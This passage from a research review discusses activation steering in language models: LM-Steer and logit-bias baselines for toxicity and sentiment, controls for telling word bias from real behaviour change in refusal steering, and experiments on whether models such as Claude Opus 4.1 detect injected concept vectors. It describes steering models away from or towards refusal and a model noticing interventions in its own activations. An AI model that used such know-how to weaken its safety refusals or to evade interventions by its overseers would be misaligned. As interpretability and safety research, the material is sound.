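*Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LM-Steer, which changes only the rows of the unembedding matrix. It replaces each row $e$ with $e + \epsilon Q e$, where $Q$ is a matrix trained on labelled text and $\epsilon$ sets the strength. If $c$ is the final state, the token's logit changes by $\epsilon\, c^\top Q e$. This change depends on the context, so it isn't a fixed logit bias, but it doesn't alter what the layers compute within a pass.

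Han and colleagues also tested a "soft blacklist", a logit bias with one learned number per token, and showed that adding a trained vector to the final state has a similar effect. To test toxicity, they had the models continue each of 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. To test sentiment, they steered the models towards positive text and used another classifier to count the positive continuations.

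| | Toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations | Positive continuations of neutral prompts | Positive continuations of negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.527 | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Soft blacklist | 0.270 | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| LM-Steer | 0.249 | 90.7% | 41.2% |

A fixed logit bias was enough to halve the toxicity score and produce positive continuations for most neutral openings. It was weaker when steering against the prompt, and its positive text was much less natural. That text had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts it, of 99, compared with 41 for LM-Steer and 29 for unsteered GPT-2. The comparison with unsteered GPT-2 is loose because that figure comes from the smallest GPT-2 and the steered figures come from a larger one.

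The classifiers may also exaggerate the change. Four students compared continuations from LM-Steer and unsteered GPT-2. They judged LM-Steer's less toxic in 24.5% of cases, GPT-2's less toxic in 19.0%, and the two equal in the rest. The automatic score takes the worst of 25 attempts, so it reflects rare failures that a reader of single continuations would seldom see. Han and colleagues say that their method suits conditions that concern wording and can't easily handle techniques that depend on logical reasoning, such as persuasion.

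The closest recent comparison for maths is by Sinii and colleagues. Their last-layer vectors act much like a soft blacklist and recovered far less of the gain from fine-tuning than the best single vectors did.

### Controls for generated text

Five controls help to distinguish a bias towards certain words from a broader change in behaviour.

| Control | Expected if the vector only favours words | Expected if later layers change the behaviour |
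|---|---|---|
| Replace the vector with its direct effect, as a logit bias of the same size | The behaviour stays | The behaviour mostly disappears |
| Supply the opening word and don't steer | The behaviour stays | The behaviour mostly disappears |
| Steer, but forbid the promoted words | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour continues in other words |
| Steer replies in another language | No effect, or stray words from the original language | The behaviour appears in the new language |
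| Swap the meanings of the answer labels | The model favours the same label | The model favours the other label |

The logit bias has to match the vector in size, because a strong enough bias towards "Sorry" will produce refusals regardless of the vector's effect. The easiest way to match them is to add $\alpha v$ after the last layer, at the same positions. If this doesn't reproduce the behaviour, the vector may still act as a word bias, since later layers can turn an early vector into a constant bias towards a few words, as they did with Yang and colleagues' vectors for film reviews. A researcher can check for this by averaging the steered model's logit changes over many texts and adding the average as a fixed bias. If this second bias reproduces the behaviour on new prompts, the vector acts as a word bias that the later layers helped to compute.

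Sinii and colleagues gave the unsteered model the opening word "To", and Wu and colleagues gave it tool names. In both cases the unsteered model reproduced most of the effect. A researcher can also run the opposite test by starting the reply with "Sure, here is" and then steering towards refusal. A vector that only favours "Sorry" as an opening should do little here, so a refusal suggests that the vector does more than change the first word. The test also needs an unsteered run from the same opening, because a model with deeper safety training may abandon the answer without steering.

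Forbidding words means setting their logits to minus infinity while the model writes. As in the projection test, the result depends on the list. If the list is too short, the vector can still promote words such as "Unfortunately", and if it is too long, even the unsteered model can't refuse in its usual way. Researchers should therefore apply the same ban to unsteered replies to dangerous requests. The score has to measure the meaning of the reply, because the ban automatically lowers a count of promoted words, such as the one Arad and colleagues used.

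The language control works because "Sorry" is an unlikely start to a German reply. If a vector built from English prompts makes the model refuse in fluent German, an English word bias can't be the reason. But the vector's word list may include German words too. Shi and colleagues found both English and Chinese words in the list for their "hiding" vector, so researchers need to check the list for German refusal words before they steer.

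Researchers can swap labels when a question has fixed answers. If a vector raises "yes" in reply to "Is this request harmful?", they can test for a word bias by asking "Is this request harmless?" and checking whether "yes" rises again. Zhao and colleagues used the same principle when they worded their question so that the answer for a harmful request was "Certainly" rather than a word of refusal. The reworded question may start with a different gap between the logits of the two answers, so the change in logits is a better measure than the number of answers that flip.

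### Can a model notice an added vector?

The distinction matters for the experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey tells a Claude model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. He injects a thought by adding a difference-of-means vector for a word such as "bread" from just before the question until the end of the reply. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a thought and then named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without a vector, none of the production models claimed to detect anything.

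The model's claim of detection is more interesting than its naming of the concept. Once the reply says that the thought is about something, a vector for "bread" makes "bread" a likely next word. If concept vectors generally push a model from "no" to "yes", the claim of detection is a word bias too. If they don't, later layers must have responded to something about the altered state itself. The lack of false alarms doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a push towards "yes" would also be present only when the vector is.

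To test whether the vectors simply biased the model toward "yes", Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the answer is no, such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" and "Are you a human?" The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise. The model might also claim a detection just to get a chance to mention the concept, so he reworded the prompt to let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18% over 50 trials.

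Another of his results is harder to explain as detection. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without describing the set-up, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. Only two of the 50 replies hinted at the injected concept. The model may have detected the injection without identifying the concept, but a bias towards "yes" would produce the same pattern.

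### The objection from logits

*Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post that repeats the experiment on 14 open models, argues that counting answers can hide a bias. Suppose a vector adds 4 to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If this difference starts at −8, as it might when the model is asked whether penguins live at the North Pole, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, and the model still almost always answers "no". If it starts at −3, as it might for a strange question about injected thoughts, the probability rises from 5% to 73%. Lindsey's control questions could therefore produce almost no "yes" answers even though the vector shifts the difference equally on every question.

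In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) measured the logit gap between "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B. They added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. In the strongest case, the gap moved 3.19 logits towards "yes". On factual questions whose answer is no, it moved 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses the same kind of control and also attributes the rise in "yes" to a shift that doesn't depend on the question.

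Hahami and colleagues steered only the sentence and read the logits later, at the start of the answer, so the shift they found isn't a direct effect. Attention must have carried the steering's influence there, and the later layers turned it into the same push on two words for every question. The shift wasn't always towards "yes", since for injections at layer 8 and above it averaged slightly towards "no".

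They then used tasks that a uniform bias toward "yes" can't solve. When they steered one of ten sentences and asked which one, the model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, and it identified the more strongly steered of two sentences up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the vector was added in the early layers. A vector added that early might simply make the representations of a sentence's words unusual in later layers, so the model could be finding the odd sentence much as it would find one with a misplaced word.

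The forum post's results are more mixed than its argument suggests. Across the 14 models, the average shift on the detection question was almost exactly the same as on factual questions. But the difference between the two shifts varied widely by model, from 4.14 logits in favour of detection in the smallest Qwen model to 2.83 against it in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The near-zero average difference therefore doesn't rule out detection in some of the models.

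The post also swapped the labels by asking "Was this a control trial?", so that "no" meant a detection. It then asked factual questions whose answer is obviously yes, and in several models injection pushed these answers towards "no". The post concludes that vectors tend to shrink the gap between the two answers, whichever is ahead. One possible reason is that a long vector raises the divisor in the final normalisation. When "no" is ahead, a smaller gap makes random sampling draw "yes" more often, but it can't put "yes" ahead. Lindsey's published examples include detections in replies where the model always took the most likely token, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation in Opus 4.1.

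### Replies to the objection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little general bias towards "yes". They also used the logit lens on trials where the models denied detecting anything. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without injection. On ordinary questions whose answer is no, injection lowered this ratio. This test doesn't rely on final answers, so it addresses much of the forum post's objection, at least for these two models.

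But Qwen was biased towards "yes" on questions that resembled the original one. At many layers, it claimed that another model had received an injection as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Even at a layer where it made the claim about another model less often, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one strength, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent replies that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it still said "yes" to the real question more often than to any of these controls. Part of the effect therefore depends on the style of the prompt, and the remainder is smaller than the raw detection rate.

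In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Gemma 3 27B detects steering vectors. They found that many of the MLP features that directly promote "No" over "Yes" are active by default and are suppressed when a vector is added to the residual stream. Resetting the main ones to their unsteered values cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same to the features that most promote "Yes" had little effect. The model therefore claims to detect a vector largely because later layers stop promoting "No", which is a reprocessed effect.

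A test with reversed vectors supports this. The direct effect of $-v$ is the opposite of that of $v$, so if one favours "yes", the other favours "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detects relatively often and steered with the difference between their vectors, in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model claimed a detection in both directions, which the direct effect alone could not cause. For pairs of concepts that the model rarely detects, the figure was 3.2%.

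The model also still detected the injection when the prompt rewarded detection but penalized mentioning any concept, a mild version of forbidding the promoted words. To study naming separately, the researchers supplied the opening "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish. It named the right concept more often the later the layer at which they injected the vector, while unprompted detection peaked at middle layers. Naming thus behaves like a direct effect and detection like a reprocessed one. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, the model named the concept correctly much less often when they stopped steering at the end of the prompt.

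Stopping the vector before the question rules out a direct effect on the answer. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes such an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The earlier injection alone changed the probability of "yes" by less than 1% on average. When the prompt also explained how a model could have access to its earlier states, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, according to Macar and colleagues' summary, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The information could have reached the answer only through attention to the cached keys and values.

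These results make a direct push towards "yes" an unlikely explanation for the larger models, but they don't show that a model recognises a particular thought. In the forum post's mismatch test, injecting "masquerades" while asking about "oceans" shifted answers towards "yes" as much as injecting "oceans" did, and none of the 14 models showed a significant difference. When Lederman and Mahowald's Qwen model named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Both findings would make sense if later layers drop a default "no" whenever the activations are unusual. This could also explain the claims about hands, if that question relies on the same default.
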